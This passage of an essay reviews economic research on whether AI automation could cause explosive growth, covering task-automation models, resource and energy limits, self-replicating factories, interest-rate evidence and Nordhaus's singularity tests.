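| 10% | 10% | 7% | 5% |
| 30% | 30% | 21% | 15% |

The condition is necessary but not sufficient, since the economy must also build enough machines. For output to reach infinity at some date, machines must take over the last human task by then, and the automation rate must rise without limit as that date approaches. On a hyperbolic path with ε = 1 and σ = 0.3, machines would have to take over tasks at a rate of 7 per cent a year when ten years remain and 70 per cent a year when one year remains.

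These figures suggest that the speed of automation matters more than the exact value of σ, as long as σ is well below 1. According to ChatGPT, machines have in the past taken over 1.7 per cent of the remaining tasks each year. At that rate, automation can sustain annual growth of 2.4 per cent if σ is 0.3 and 3.4 per cent if σ is 0.5, neither of which is close to explosive. If machines took over 30 per cent of the remaining tasks each year, output could grow by 30 per cent a year even if σ were zero.

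Partial automation can still allow a very large increase in output, because the whole workforce can move into the remaining tasks. The table shows how many times 2023 output the economy could produce if machines did all the other tasks in unlimited quantities. It uses Jones and Tonetti's figures for 2023, when people did 19 per cent of tasks and earned 58 per cent of income, and holds the size and skill of the workforce constant.

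| Tasks that always need people | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.6 | 3.2 | 6.2 |
| 3% | 12 | 18 | 69 |
| 1% | 45 | 85 | 620 |

With 3 per cent of tasks permanently human and σ at 0.3, the economy could grow by 30 per cent a year for almost a decade before reaching the ceiling. After that, growth would depend on the workforce and on how fast people improve, a rate Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5 per cent a year. A permanent need for people would therefore prevent a singularity but not necessarily a period of explosive growth.

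In the private-business projection, whether machines ever do the last tasks makes little difference for decades. Jones and Tonetti compare paths on which machines eventually do all tasks, almost all, or all but 3 per cent, and the three paths are indistinguishable for the next 75 years.

### Whether the past is a guide

The slow projection assumes that machines will spread to new tasks roughly as they have since 1950. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) accepts the model as a way of measuring past automation but doubts that it will persuade people who expect AI to be different. Decades of data contain very little of the progress of the past three to five years. The parameters that Jones and Tonetti treat as fixed, including the returns to research, might change once AI does the work.

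If AI's critics and enthusiasts disagree mainly about how fast automation will be, a projection based on its historical speed cannot settle their disagreement. Jones and Tonetti partly answer this objection with their computer scenario, in which the same model produces a growth explosion within 40 years. But that scenario uses the rate from an industry in which machines took over about 4 per cent of the remaining tasks each year, and AI might automate tasks faster or slower.

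Coey suggests several changes to Jones and Tonetti's model, including letting researchers concentrate on the bottlenecks. In the model, a new idea improves machines at all tasks by the same percentage, but real companies have a strong incentive to work on whatever is scarce and expensive. Similarly, in Farboodi, Koh and Xia's model, more capital goes to the tasks with the least data when tasks are hard to substitute for one another. However, companies have had this incentive throughout the period since 1950, so the historical automation rate already includes its effect. It would speed up automation in future only if it became stronger, or if AI made researchers better at responding to it.

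Coey also suggests adding digital workers, which firms could multiply by investing. This would change less than it seems to, because machines in the model can already replace people completely within a task. Digital workers would matter if they could do many different tasks as soon as they arrived, which would amount to fast automation.

In Jones and Tonetti's model, the remaining tasks get steadily harder to automate, at a rate they fit to data ending between 2017 and 2023. Bayesian Investor argues in a post that AI broke with this pattern about a decade ago, when systems began to transfer what they learned from one task to another. Citing METR's finding that AI can complete longer and longer tasks, Bayesian Investor expects robots that can do general work about as well as a typical person around 2030. The model implies that this will not happen until the 2040s or later. According to the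 post, this difference explains nearly all of the gap between Jones's fastest scenario, 13 per cent growth by 2040, and Bayesian Investor's forecast of at least 30 per cent.

The evidence for a break is much stronger in cognitive work than in physical work. The post extends the trend from cognitive to physical work mainly by assertion, with support from two robotics papers on dexterity. Jones points out in the May slides that driverless cars are still spreading more than 20 years after they first attracted wide attention in a 2005 race. Judging a job by its most visible task can also mislead. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, but there are now more of them, on higher pay, because they do much more than read scans.

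Jones and Tonetti list jobs that they expect people to keep for at least several decades, including comforting a confused patient with dementia at night, rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten and playing professional sport. These jobs would limit growth in different ways, because building a factory requires electrical work but not professional sport. If the last human tasks were all in services that people buy for their own sake, the stock of machines could keep growing explosively while those services grew slowly. Total output would then depend on how much people wanted human company and performances compared with goods that had become almost free.

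Bayesian Investor accepts that weak links will still limit growth after 2030, but expects most of them to be things like energy rather than human labour.

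## Land, energy and materials

Even if machines could do every job, they would still need land, energy and metal. How much these needs slow growth depends on how heavily output relies on natural resources and how easily machines and better technology can make up for a shortage.

### How large a fixed factor growth can bear

Suppose machines do all the production and all the research, but output also needs a fixed amount of land, W:

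Y = A K^(1−κ) W^κ

Land here stands for natural resources in general, and κ is its share of output. Machines now have diminishing returns, because each new one has less land to work with. If the stock of machines keeps pace with output, K is proportional to A K^(1−κ), and therefore to A^(1/κ). Technology that is 1 per cent better eventually supports 1/κ per cent more machines. These machines also do research, and each extra 1 per cent of research eventually improves technology by r per cent. Growth explodes if the feedback returns more than the original 1 per cent:

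r/κ > 1

Trammell and Korinek point out that the same model, with people in place of machines, describes Kremer's pre-industrial economy.

If r is 0.32 and the land share κ is 5 per cent, slightly more than today's, r/κ is 6.4, far above the threshold. If the land share is 40 per cent, r/κ falls to 0.8 and growth fades. According to Trammell and Korinek, the land share is not noticeably rising today.

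Land's share also affects how quickly growth accelerates. With λ and φ as in the earlier example of full automation (1 and −2.1), capital follows the usual equation with

ε = (λ − κ(1−φ))/(2−φ)

The table shows what happens if capital starts out growing by 20 per cent a year.

| Land's share | r/κ | ε | Growth of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.24 | infinite after about 20 years |
| 5% | 6.4 | 0.21 | infinite after 24 years |
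| 20% | 1.6 | 0.09 | infinite after 54 years |
| 30% | 1.07 | 0.02 | infinite after about 290 years |
| 40% | 0.8 | −0.06 | falls to 13% after 50 years and 9% after 100 |

A land share of 5 per cent delays the explosion by only about four years. A share of 40 per cent prevents it, but after a century capital is still growing by 9 per cent a year.

### When the resource is essential

These results depend on the Cobb–Douglas function, in which land keeps the same share of output however scarce it becomes. If the elasticity of substitution between machines and natural resources (σ) is below 1, resources are essential. Their share of output then rises as machines multiply, and they become a weak link, as human tasks do.

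Suppose resources earn 5 per cent of output today and technology stays the same. If extra machines multiply output by F, the resource share rises to

5% × F^((1−σ)/σ)

Once the share passes r, or 32 per cent, the condition for an explosion no longer holds. The table shows how much the economy can expand before then, and the most that extra machines could raise output.

| σ | Increase in machines before the share reaches 32% | Increase in output by then | Largest possible increase in output |
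|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.6 times | 2.2 times | 3.6 times |
| 0.5 | 8.9 times | 6.4 times | 20 times |
| 0.8 | 6,400 times | 1,700 times | 160,000 times |

Trammell and Korinek expect a substantial period of accelerating growth before resources become scarce enough to slow it. On these figures, they are right if σ is 0.8, but if σ is 0.3, growth stops accelerating soon after output doubles.

Better technology can raise the ceiling by getting more output from each unit of the resource. In the long run, output is then roughly ZW, where W is the amount of the resource and Z is how efficiently the economy uses it, so output grows only through research into efficiency. The condition for an explosion becomes r > 1, as if κ had risen to 1. With r at 0.32, growth eventually slows even though machines do all the work.

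Estimates of σ for energy are often far below 1 over a few years and much higher over longer periods, because firms need time to replace equipment. Trammell and Korinek infer that the resource share has stayed low only because people kept inventing ways to use resources more efficiently. The share, now 5 per cent, could therefore rise if machines multiplied faster than such inventions arrived.

The Industrial Revolution is an encouraging precedent. From 1750 onwards, population, wages and the stock of machinery all grew quickly. If production had still depended on land as it did before, land rents would have soared, but they stayed almost flat. *Explosive growth from substitution*, a post about an economic study of the period, attributes this to steam power and to coal, which replaced farmland and organic fuels. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, guess that resources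 will not be the bottleneck, because efficiency, substitution and better mining have always overcome shortages before. But those adjustments happened over decades, and an economy that doubled every year would allow much less time.

Erdil and Besiroglu use history to estimate the risk of a new bottleneck. Growth has sped up roughly thirtyfold since the farming era, and they count one new bottleneck in that time, slow population growth. If that rate is typical, there is a 40 per cent chance that another bottleneck appears before growth speeds up tenfold, though a single past case is weak evidence. After looking at land and energy directly, they think such limits are unlikely to block explosive growth.

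### How fast an automated economy could copy itself

Damon Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), uses engineering data instead of growth theory. Binder's four-post series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) estimates how fast factories could build more factories if robots and AI replaced every worker but technology otherwise stayed the same.

The method relies on input-output tables, in which governments record what each industry buys from every other. Steelmakers, for example, buy ore, coal and electricity. Binder combines US tables for 398 industries with data on how much equipment each industry uses and how fast that equipment wears out. The calculation then finds the mix of industries that could expand fastest if they reinvested everything they made. Economists call the growth rate of this mix the von Neumann growth rate.

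In the simplest case, factories worth $100 billion produce $61 billion of new factories a year, after replacing whatever wears out. They grow at a rate of 0.61 a year and, with continuous compounding, double in 1.1 years. This is Binder's result for the United States, assuming free labour and plants running as they do now. The table adds further costs one at a time.

| Costs included | Years to double, plants run as now | Years to double, plants run day and night |
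|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Robots and computers to replace workers | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Poorer ores and a switch from fossil fuels | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Delays in construction and delivery | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Some output consumed instead of reinvested | 3.0 | 2.2 |

Replacing workers adds little because Binder assumes that a robot body costs $30,000 and does the work of about four people. If robots and computing cost ten times as much and plants run as they do now, the doubling time rises from 1.2 to 2.1 years. Rich countries other than the United States also have short doubling times with free labour, from about 1.0 year in France to 1.8 years in Germany. This range excludes Ireland and the United Kingdom, where Binder considers the results unreliable.

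In the fastest-growing economy, construction would rise from 5 per cent of production today to 20, machinery from 1 per cent to 17, and basic metals from less than 1 per cent to 7. Reaching this mix would take time because the United States currently makes too few machines. Binder uses energy output as a rough measure of the economy's size and finds that, with construction delays and realistic saving, energy output would take about four to five years to double. If half of output is saved and the average delay is six months, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second takes 2.3.

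Davidson and Hadshar had already guessed that robots could double in number in about a year, compared with six years for the most recent doubling. They also note in *The Industrial Explosion* that the number of robots grows at a constant rate if robot technology stays the same and resources are plentiful. Binder's economy also grows exponentially, though more than ten times as fast as today's. The calculation therefore gives a starting speed, g0, but does not show whether growth would then accelerate.

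### Objections to the calculation

A reader who reposted *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse 2026), an interview with Binder, commented that the analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but does very little to establish how likely it is. Binder's own conclusion is also conditional. Binder argues that anyone who forecasts slow growth is implicitly forecasting that full automation will not happen, which is a claim about technology, not economics.

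Industry averages could also hide a bottleneck. Some readers suspect the most advanced computer chips would be one, since chipmakers need specialised equipment that takes years to order and install. Binder doubts this because chips are a small part of the capital the economy needs, but has not studied chipmaking in detail. If chips are essential, a shortage could limit growth even though they account for a small share of spending, as is true of natural resources.

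Switching from fossil fuels slows growth more than the table shows. The table represents the switch by doubling the capital that mining needs, which lowers the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.70 with plants running day and night. When Binder models the new power supply directly, the rate falls to 0.50 with nuclear power and 0.45 with solar panels and four hours of battery storage. The solar economy takes 1.5 years to double, excluding construction delays, and four hours of storage would not last through the night.

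### Metals and fuels

Metals limit growth because a larger economy needs more of them and miners use the best ore first. Nearly all the copper ever mined, about 800 million tonnes, is still in use in buildings and equipment, so doubling the capital stock means mining roughly that much again. Miners now work ore that is about 0.5 per cent copper. Binder estimates that this would fall to 0.25 per cent in an economy five times today's size, where each tonne of copper would need about twice as much mining equipment. At ten times today's size, the ore would be close to 0.1 per cent copper. Below that level, copper atoms are locked inside ordinary rock, and extracting them could take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy.

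Aluminium can replace copper in most electrical equipment, though it makes the equipment somewhat bulkier. Both aluminium and iron are plentiful. Binder concludes that poorer ores would lower the growth rate by only about 0.02 a year.

Oil is a more serious constraint because people burn most of it. People have already used about half of all recoverable oil. Building a second economy the size of today's would take 700 to 1,000 billion of the remaining 1,500 billion barrels, and an economy five times today's size would need more oil than remains. Natural gas would last until the economy was eight to ten times as large as today's. Coal would last much longer, but burning it on that scale would be disastrous for the climate. An automated economy would therefore have to change its energy supply within its first few doublings.

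### Faster methods and the energy needed to build energy

Binder's estimate of a one-year doubling time assumes that robots work exactly as people do now. But robots would not need offices, canteens or driver's cabs, and they would make some old production methods attractive again. A steel mill in 1947 used far more workers and much less machinery than a modern one, which is an advantage when labour is nearly free and machinery is scarce. Using such methods, and building cheaper equipment that wears out sooner, could shorten the doubling time to between four and eight months. Binder is confident about the savings on offices but much less so about the rest.

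Energy limits how much technology could speed up growth. The energy payback time is how long a power supply takes to produce the energy that went into building it. If this is one year, as it roughly is for today's solar panels, an economy that runs on them cannot grow faster than a continuous rate of 100% a year, so it needs at least eight months to double.

Binder's design for a faster system uses thin plastic sheets of solar cells, which robots roll out over the ground and replace after a year. Including batteries and 1,000 kilometres of power lines, the system generates as much energy as it took to make in about ten days. Binder estimates that its doubling time is between ten days and a month after counting the factories that make it and the delays between steps. These figures are lower limits rather than forecasts, and the design depends on a type of solar cell that nobody yet makes on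 a large scale and a battery catalyst that researchers have tested for only hundreds of hours. Binder also thinks vehicles, robots and chips might be harder to multiply than power supplies because their supply chains are longer.

### The energy ceiling

The world uses energy at a rate of roughly 20 terawatts (trillion watts), and the Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight, 6,000 times as much. If energy use rises in proportion to output, it reaches that ceiling in 33 years when output grows by 30 per cent a year, and in about 440 years when output grows by 2 per cent a year.

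Published estimates of the ceiling vary widely. Trammell and Korinek count only the sunlight that reaches the ground, which is a little over 5,000 times energy use. Forethought's essay *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* suggests that solar power on Earth could raise the energy supply about 3,000-fold. Covering all the world's land with solar panels would leave nowhere to grow food, but Binder calculates that it would supply 6,000 terawatts, about 330 times current use, which Binder puts at 18 terawatts.

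Erdil and Besiroglu put sunlight at 44,000 terawatts and human energy use at 40 terawatts, a ratio of about 1,100, but both figures look wrong. The Earth intercepts about 174,000 terawatts of sunlight, roughly four times their figure, and their figure for energy use is about twice the usual estimate.

| Ceiling | Multiple of today's energy use | Years at 30% growth | Years at 2% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
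| Panels on all land (Binder) | 330 | 22 | 290 |
| Erdil and Besiroglu's figures | 1,100 | 27 | 350 |
| Solar power on Earth (Forethought) | 3,000 | 31 | 400 |
| Sunlight reaching the ground (Trammell and Korinek) | 5,000 | 32 | 430 |
| All sunlight the Earth absorbs | 6,000 | 33 | 440 |

The dates are not very sensitive to the inputs. At 30 per cent growth, an eighteenfold difference between the lowest and highest ceilings changes the date by only 11 years, and doubling the output from each unit of energy would postpone it by less than three years.

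Other limits could take effect sooner. Built-up areas cover about 1.5 million of the Earth's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land, according to Erdil and Besiroglu. If these areas had to expand in proportion to output, and output grew by 30 per cent a year, they would fill the rest in 16 years. Binder's solar sheets would exhaust today's reserves of iodine and caesium at about 100 terawatts, unless producers took iodine from seawater and designed cells without caesium.

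Forethought estimates that capturing sunlight throughout the solar system could increase the energy supply another billionfold, which would allow 79 more years of growth at 30 per cent a year.

The speed of light limits how fast an economy can reach new resources. Erdil and Besiroglu cite this as an example of an input that investment cannot speed up. If resources were spread evenly through space, the amount within reach would grow at most with the cube of time. At that pace, its annual growth rate would be 3 divided by the number of years since expansion began, or 3 per cent after a century and 0.3 per cent after a thousand years. Resource use would then grow more slowly than exponentially, however capable machines became.

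### Environmental decoupling

An economy could put off these limits by using fewer resources per unit of output. Several rich countries have achieved absolute environmental decoupling from carbon, with emissions falling while their economies grew. The world as a whole has achieved only relative environmental decoupling from energy, since energy use has grown, though more slowly than output. Material extraction has also kept rising. Carbon is probably the easiest case, because a wind farm can replace a coal-fired power station without reducing the supply of electricity, while buildings and machines always require some materials.

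*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) concludes that explosive growth could be catastrophic for the environment. It takes a post-growth position, which holds that rich countries should stop pursuing GDP growth and aim for human wellbeing within environmental limits. Post-growth researchers argue that economic activity is closely tied to energy and material use, that extra income does little for people whose needs are met, and that growth in rich countries has been slowing anyway.

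Most studies of AI's effects on the environment reach positive conclusions, but O'Neill and colleagues object that they mainly examine particular uses, such as making a factory more efficient. Greater efficiency also makes production cheaper, so people produce and consume more, which economists call the rebound effect. O'Neill and colleagues expect the scale of an AI-driven economy to outweigh any savings from efficiency.

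They do not estimate how quickly an automated economy could become more efficient, but arithmetic supports their concern. If output grows by 2 per cent a year, resource use per unit of output must fall by 2 per cent a year to keep total resource use constant. If output grows by 30 per cent a year, it must fall by 23 per cent a year. Binder's calculation also supports their concern, because the fastest-growing economy has a lot of construction, machinery and metals. Rich countries have economised on materials partly by moving into services, and an industrial explosion would reverse that shift.

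The argument is weaker as a forecast that growth will stop, because an economy can keep growing while it does great environmental damage. O'Neill and colleagues propose legal caps on resource use, partly to prevent the rebound effect. In the growth models, a cap would turn an expandable resource into a fixed factor. The cap's effect on growth would then depend on κ and σ, so capping a resource that is easy to replace might protect the environment while reducing output only slightly.

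Falling resource use per unit of output does not by itself make growth super-exponential. Output equals the resources used multiplied by the output from each unit, Z, so

g_Y = g_W + g_Z

If a cap keeps resource use constant and resource efficiency, Z, rises by 2 per cent a year, output also grows by 2 per cent a year. Output then shows absolute environmental decoupling from any resource whose use per unit of output falls by more than 2 per cent a year, but its growth is still exponential. Growth becomes faster than exponential only if the rate of efficiency improvement keeps rising.

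Physical limits make it hard to keep cutting the energy needed to produce basic materials. The best iron and aluminium plants already use about twice the thermodynamic minimum, and Binder notes that decades of engineering have barely narrowed the gap. Further savings would have to come mainly from using less metal, or from goods whose value depends little on materials, such as software.

### Ceilings and speed limits

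Sunlight and land limit how large output can become, while payback times and construction delays limit how fast it can grow before it reaches that size. Only the limits on speed can prevent super-exponential growth from the start.

Binder illustrates the effect of delay with a simple equation. Suppose machines produce new machines at a rate a, but each takes τ years to come into use. The growth rate g then satisfies

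g = a e^(−gτ)

If a is 1 and there is no delay, the number of machines grows at a rate of 1.0 a year. With a delay of one year, the rate falls to 0.57. Making the machines ten times as productive only about triples that rate, to 1.75. Better technology still speeds up growth, but by less and less unless the delay shrinks too.

If an economy's energy supply doubled every year, the economy would grow exponentially and reach 5,000 times today's energy use in just over 12 years. In the earlier example of full automation without land, where nothing limits how fast the economy can grow, capital reaches 5,000 times its starting level in about year 18. Growth is still accelerating at that point, and capital in the model becomes infinite two or three years later.

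## Investment, forecasts and economic data

Physical limits determine how fast an economy could grow if people invested enough. Most of the models described so far assume that investment, because they fix the share of output that goes into new machines. But people who expect to be much richer in ten years have a reason to spend more now and save less, which could slow growth or delay its acceleration.

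### How much people would choose to save

Economists usually describe this choice with two numbers. The first, ω, is impatience, the yearly rate at which people discount the future. The second, γ, measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If γ is 2, someone who consumes 1 per cent more values an extra dollar 2 per cent less. People save until the interest rate just compensates them for waiting, which gives

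i = ω + γg

where i is the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) and g is growth in consumption per person.

In the AK economy, where machines make everything, a new machine earns A − δ a year. The interest rate has to match that return, so growth is

g = (A − δ − ω)/γ

The table assumes that 5 per cent of machines wear out each year and that ω is 2 per cent.

| γ | Growth if A = 0.3 | Share of output invested | Growth if A = 0.6 | Share of output invested |
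|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 93% | 53% | 97% |
| 2 | 11.5% | 55% | 26.5% | 53% |
| 4 | 5.8% | 36% | 13% | 30% |

With γ at 4, people respond to better machines by investing a smaller share of output. The growth rate still more than doubles, because each machine produces twice as much. A preference for consuming now therefore lowers the growth rate, but the rate keeps rising as long as technology keeps improving.

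The table compares economies in which A never changes. If γ is above 1 and people foresee that A will rise, they consume more immediately, which leaves less output for machines in the early years. If the research that raises A is also funded from output, low saving delays the better technology too.

### A planner who chooses how much to invest

In *GATE* (2025), a model by the research group Epoch AI, an imaginary planner makes this choice for the whole world. At each moment, the planner divides output among consumption, chips, research on chips and software, and other capital, aiming to get the most value from consumption over all time. More computing power lets AI do more tasks. Tasks are hard to substitute for one another (σ is about 0.6 by default), and expanding chip production quickly costs extra.

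According to Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, the planner's best choice is to invest $25 trillion in AI in 2025, or 24 per cent of world output. According to the model's documentation, the major AI firms spent an estimated $200 billion in 2024. The planner invests so much because workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, so automating their work even slightly sooner is worth a great deal, and in this model the high returns outweigh the wish to consume early.

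Output then grows by 23 per cent in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho call extremely unlikely. They try three changes to make the model's results less extreme: developers capture only part of the benefit of their research, investors see a 50 per cent chance that AI will never be able to do more than 30 per cent of tasks, and workers who lose their jobs to AI never move to other tasks. The first two changes together cut initial AI investment only to about 15 per cent of output. With all three, growth is 12 per cent by the time AI can do 40 per cent of tasks, and becomes explosive at around the point of full automation.

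Potlogea and Ho treat the gap between $25 trillion and actual spending as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI. The gap is at least as much a reason to doubt the model, since investors have a strong incentive to notice returns that large. Epoch AI's launch announcement, *GATE* (2025), attributes some unrealistic predictions to the assumption that AI can replace people at every task without robots or other equipment.

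GATE cannot show whether growth would stay super-exponential, because it holds technology outside AI fixed. If research could improve that technology, growth would often become hyperbolic, and a planner who maximises consumption is hard to model when consumption becomes infinite. Once AI can do everything, the model's growth rate levels off, as in the AK economy.

### What interest rates could reveal

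GATE also leaves out interest rates, which might reflect what investors expect. If ω is 2 per cent and γ is 1, growth of 2 per cent implies a real interest rate of 4 per cent, and growth of 30 per cent implies 32 per cent. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) uses this kind of reasoning to argue that investors did not expect transformative AI by 2043. It adds that fear of an AI catastrophe should also raise rates, because people who expect to die soon would rather spend their money. High rates could therefore reflect either expectations of rapid growth or fear of catastrophe.

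Investors' expectations of explosive growth would be clearly visible in interest rates if they were nearly certain of it, but not if they saw only a modest chance. If investors see a probability q that they will be so rich when a bond matures that its repayment is worth almost nothing to them, they will pay up to a fraction q less for the bond. Over T years, this adds at most −ln(1−q)/T to its annual yield.

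| Chance of an explosion before the bond matures | Most it adds to a 10-year yield | Most it adds to a 30-year yield |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 points | 0.4 points |
| 25% | 2.9 points | 1.0 points |
| 50% | 6.9 points | 2.3 points |

In early December 2026, ten-year US government bonds paid 2.95 per cent above inflation (Lange 2026, *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation*). The 30-year real yield was about 3 per cent in August, close to an 18-year high (Robertson 2026, *Analysis-AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*). Investors would demand far higher rates if they were sure of explosive growth. But these rates are also below the 4 per cent that the equation gives for ordinary growth, so changes in rates are probably more informative than their level.

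The nominal 30-year Treasury yield rose from 4.63 per cent in late February 2026 to 5.66 per cent in early October, then fell to about 5.3 per cent by late November, according to figures in Morningstar's *30-Year Treasury Yield Falls to 5.295%* (2026). Chinn (2026), in *Is It Real?*, finds that the rise in ten-year yields up to September came mostly from real yields rather than expected inflation. Phillips (2026), in *Why the surge in bond yields could be a positive*, reports that some analysts take this as a sign that investors expect stronger growth.

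The rise in Treasury yields has plenty of other explanations. Robertson lists a US budget deficit of about 6 per cent of GDP, expected increases in central bank rates, and the end of central bank bond buying. AI companies are also borrowing heavily. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and similar firms sold almost $220 billion of bonds by mid-August, twice as much as in all of 2025, and this pushes up rates whether or not lenders expect explosive growth. EconoTimes' *Models Point to Rate Expectations Behind Much of Treasury Yield Rise* (2026) describes three models in which expected short-term rates account for much of the increase.

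Strategists at the bank ING attributed about a fifth of the recent rise in US Treasury yields to AI, mostly through expectations of growth, according to The News International's *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher* (2026). A fifth of a one-point rise is 0.2 points. Investors might demand that much extra on a 30-year bond if they saw a 6 per cent chance of explosive growth, or if they expected ordinary growth to be 0.1 or 0.2 points faster.

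In *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, Robin Brooks (2026), an economist who blames the deficit for high long-term yields, points to a fall in AI shares in November, when investors were worried about tighter rules on data centres. If hopes for AI had been holding up long-term yields, those yields should have fallen too, but the yield that markets implied for a ten-year bond bought ten years later did not. During an AI scare in October, however, the 30-year yield fell by 0.10 points in a day, despite two reports of unexpectedly high inflation (Yardeni (2026), in *AI Scare Raises Growth Fears and Lowers Bond Yields*). Neither episode is conclusive, because many other things move bond prices in a day or a week.

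High interest rates can also hold back the investment that acceleration needs. Matt King, an analyst quoted by Robertson, expects real yields to keep rising until they stop the borrowing that is driving them up. This cannot happen in the AK model, because machines always earn the interest rate. Real companies, however, have to borrow years before they know what their data centres will earn.

### Nordhaus's tests

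In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, the economist William Nordhaus (2015) looks for signs of a singularity in ordinary economic statistics. He calculates that the cost of a standard computation fell by 53 per cent a year between 1940 and 2012, but notes that this need not speed up growth, since "the economy does not run on bits alone".

The key parameter in Nordhaus's analysis is the elasticity of substitution (σ) between information and everything else. If σ is above 1, spending keeps shifting towards whatever improves fastest, and growth speeds up. In one simulation, σ is 1.25 and technology makes capital 10 per cent more productive each year. Capital's share of income slowly rises and growth accelerates, even though innovation continues at a constant rate, as Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model* explains.

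Nordhaus derived several tests from this model. Near a singularity, productivity growth should speed up, capital's share of income should approach 100 per cent, and the prices of capital goods should fall ever faster. The news site Futurism reports that, in an early version of the paper, two of seven indicators pointed to a singularity. Overcoming Bias counts six predictions, four of which the data contradicted. Trends in capital and information technology were more consistent with a singularity, but even they implied a wait of a century or more. The 2021 version puts any singularity after 2100, according to *[Link post] Are we approaching the singularity?*, a forum summary.

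Nordhaus's data come from before the current generation of AI. The table gives more recent US figures for three related measures.

| Measure | Expected near a singularity | Recent figures |
|---|---|---|
| Economic growth | Speeds up | 1.5–2% a year in August 2026 |
| Capital's share of private business income | Approaches 100% | 33% in 2000, 42% in 2023 |
| Computing's share of business income | Rises | 4.3% in 2000, 3.0% in Jones and Tonetti's latest data |

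The growth figure is an estimate of total output growth, not productivity growth, by Ashok Bhatia of the investment firm Neuberger, whom Robertson quotes. Productivity could be growing faster than output if people were working much less, but Phillips reports that new claims for unemployment benefit were close to a 57-year low in September.

Only capital's share of income is moving in the direction the tests require. If it kept rising by about 0.4 percentage points a year, as it has since 2000, it would reach 100 per cent around 2170. The rise may have continued, since by one official measure workers' share fell to a record low of 52.8 per cent in the second quarter of 2026. But workers' share can also fall without any automation, because companies make higher profits.

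Computing's falling share suggests the opposite, although the figure predates the data-centre boom of 2026. These tests would also give little warning if growth first accelerated inside the AI industry, as it does in the model by Davidson and colleagues.

### Forecasts and their assumptions

In 2024, the economist Daron Acemoglu made one of the lowest forecasts of AI's effect on productivity. He estimated that AI could profitably take over about 5 per cent of the economy's work within ten years, and that it would cut the cost of that work by about 14 per cent. Multiplying the two gives a rise in total factor productivity (TFP) of about 0.7 per cent over the decade, or less than 0.1 percentage points a year. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put larger estimates into the same formula and got about 0.7 percentage points a year.

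If AI took over half of all work and halved its cost, the formula would give a gain of 25 per cent, or 2.3 points a year for ten years. This figure is rough because the formula is accurate only for small changes, but it shows how much the low forecasts depend on the assumption that AI will do little of the economy's work. Acemoglu's inputs describe what AI could do a few years ago, and models have improved greatly since then.

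| Forecast | Result | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | Under 0.1 points a year of extra TFP growth | AI takes over about 5% of work in ten years and does not speed up research |
| Aghion and Bunel | About 0.7 points a year | Same method, but AI does more work or saves more |
| Jones and Tonetti, history continues | Growth of 2.5% by 2075 | Machines take over new tasks at their past pace |
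| Potlogea and Ho, with all three changes | 12% growth when AI can do 40% of tasks | Very large investment, and AI can eventually do every task |
| Epoch AI | Slightly better than even odds of 30% growth this century | AI can replace people in most or all tasks |

Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI*, a summary of Erdil and Besiroglu's 2023 review, names regulation, slow automation and the difficulty of making AI do what its users intend as the strongest reasons to doubt explosive growth. If AI were too unreliable for a quarter of all tasks, and those tasks were essential, explosive growth might never happen. But the authors think growth would probably still accelerate greatly even if automation took forty years.

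These forecasts cover different periods, so Acemoglu could be right about the next ten years and Epoch AI about the rest of the century. They conflict mainly over how soon AI will do a large share of the work, and growth theory cannot predict that.

### 150 years of 2 per cent growth

Jones gives a historical reason to expect little change in growth. US income per person has grown by about 2 per cent a year for 150 years, while Americans adopted electric light, the internal combustion engine, antibiotics, semiconductors and the internet. Many of these inventions also automated some research work, for example through better scientific instruments. Yet Jones writes, in a passage quoted by Conversable Economist, that none of them seems to have changed the long-run growth rate.

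But Jones adds that growth might have slowed without these inventions. If ideas keep getting harder to find, an economy needs a series of great inventions just to maintain its growth rate. AI might be the next one. It could then be extremely valuable without raising the growth rate, especially if slower population growth would otherwise have lowered that rate.

The reply is hard to test because nobody can observe how the economy would have grown without electricity. The number of researchers also rose enormously, which could explain the steady growth without a special role for any particular invention.

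The historical record is weak evidence about full automation, since every technology in it left people with essential work to do. Jones expects AI to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020, and thinks growth could eventually explode, but slowly.

### What GDP counts

Real GDP growth is roughly the average growth in the output of each good, weighted by each good's share of spending. If the output of computing rises by 50 per cent in a year, it adds 1.5 percentage points to GDP growth when computing makes up 3 per cent of spending, but only 0.5 points when it makes up 1 per cent. When the price of computing falls faster than its use grows, its share of spending shrinks, so the fastest-growing part of the economy gets less and less weight in GDP growth.

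Measured economic growth can depend enormously on which year's prices are used. Suppose computing made up 1 per cent of spending in 1970 and makes up 3 per cent now, its output rose 100 million times, and the output of everything else tripled. The economy has then grown a million times larger at 1970 prices but has only tripled at today's prices. Statistical agencies avoid both extremes by updating the prices every year. If computing's share had risen steadily, this method would show the economy growing a little over fourfold.

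The millionfold figure would be misleading, because it values every extra computation as highly as the few that people could afford in 1970. A low weight for computing may therefore be correct. If σ is below 1, more computing adds little while other things are scarce.

GDP can still miss real gains. A new product has no earlier price, so statisticians struggle to measure how much better off it makes people. If a free chatbot answers a question someone would have paid a lawyer to answer, recorded spending falls. Conversable Economist suggests that better health could be a more important benefit of AI than economic growth. GDP includes spending on a cure, but not the value of the extra years of life.

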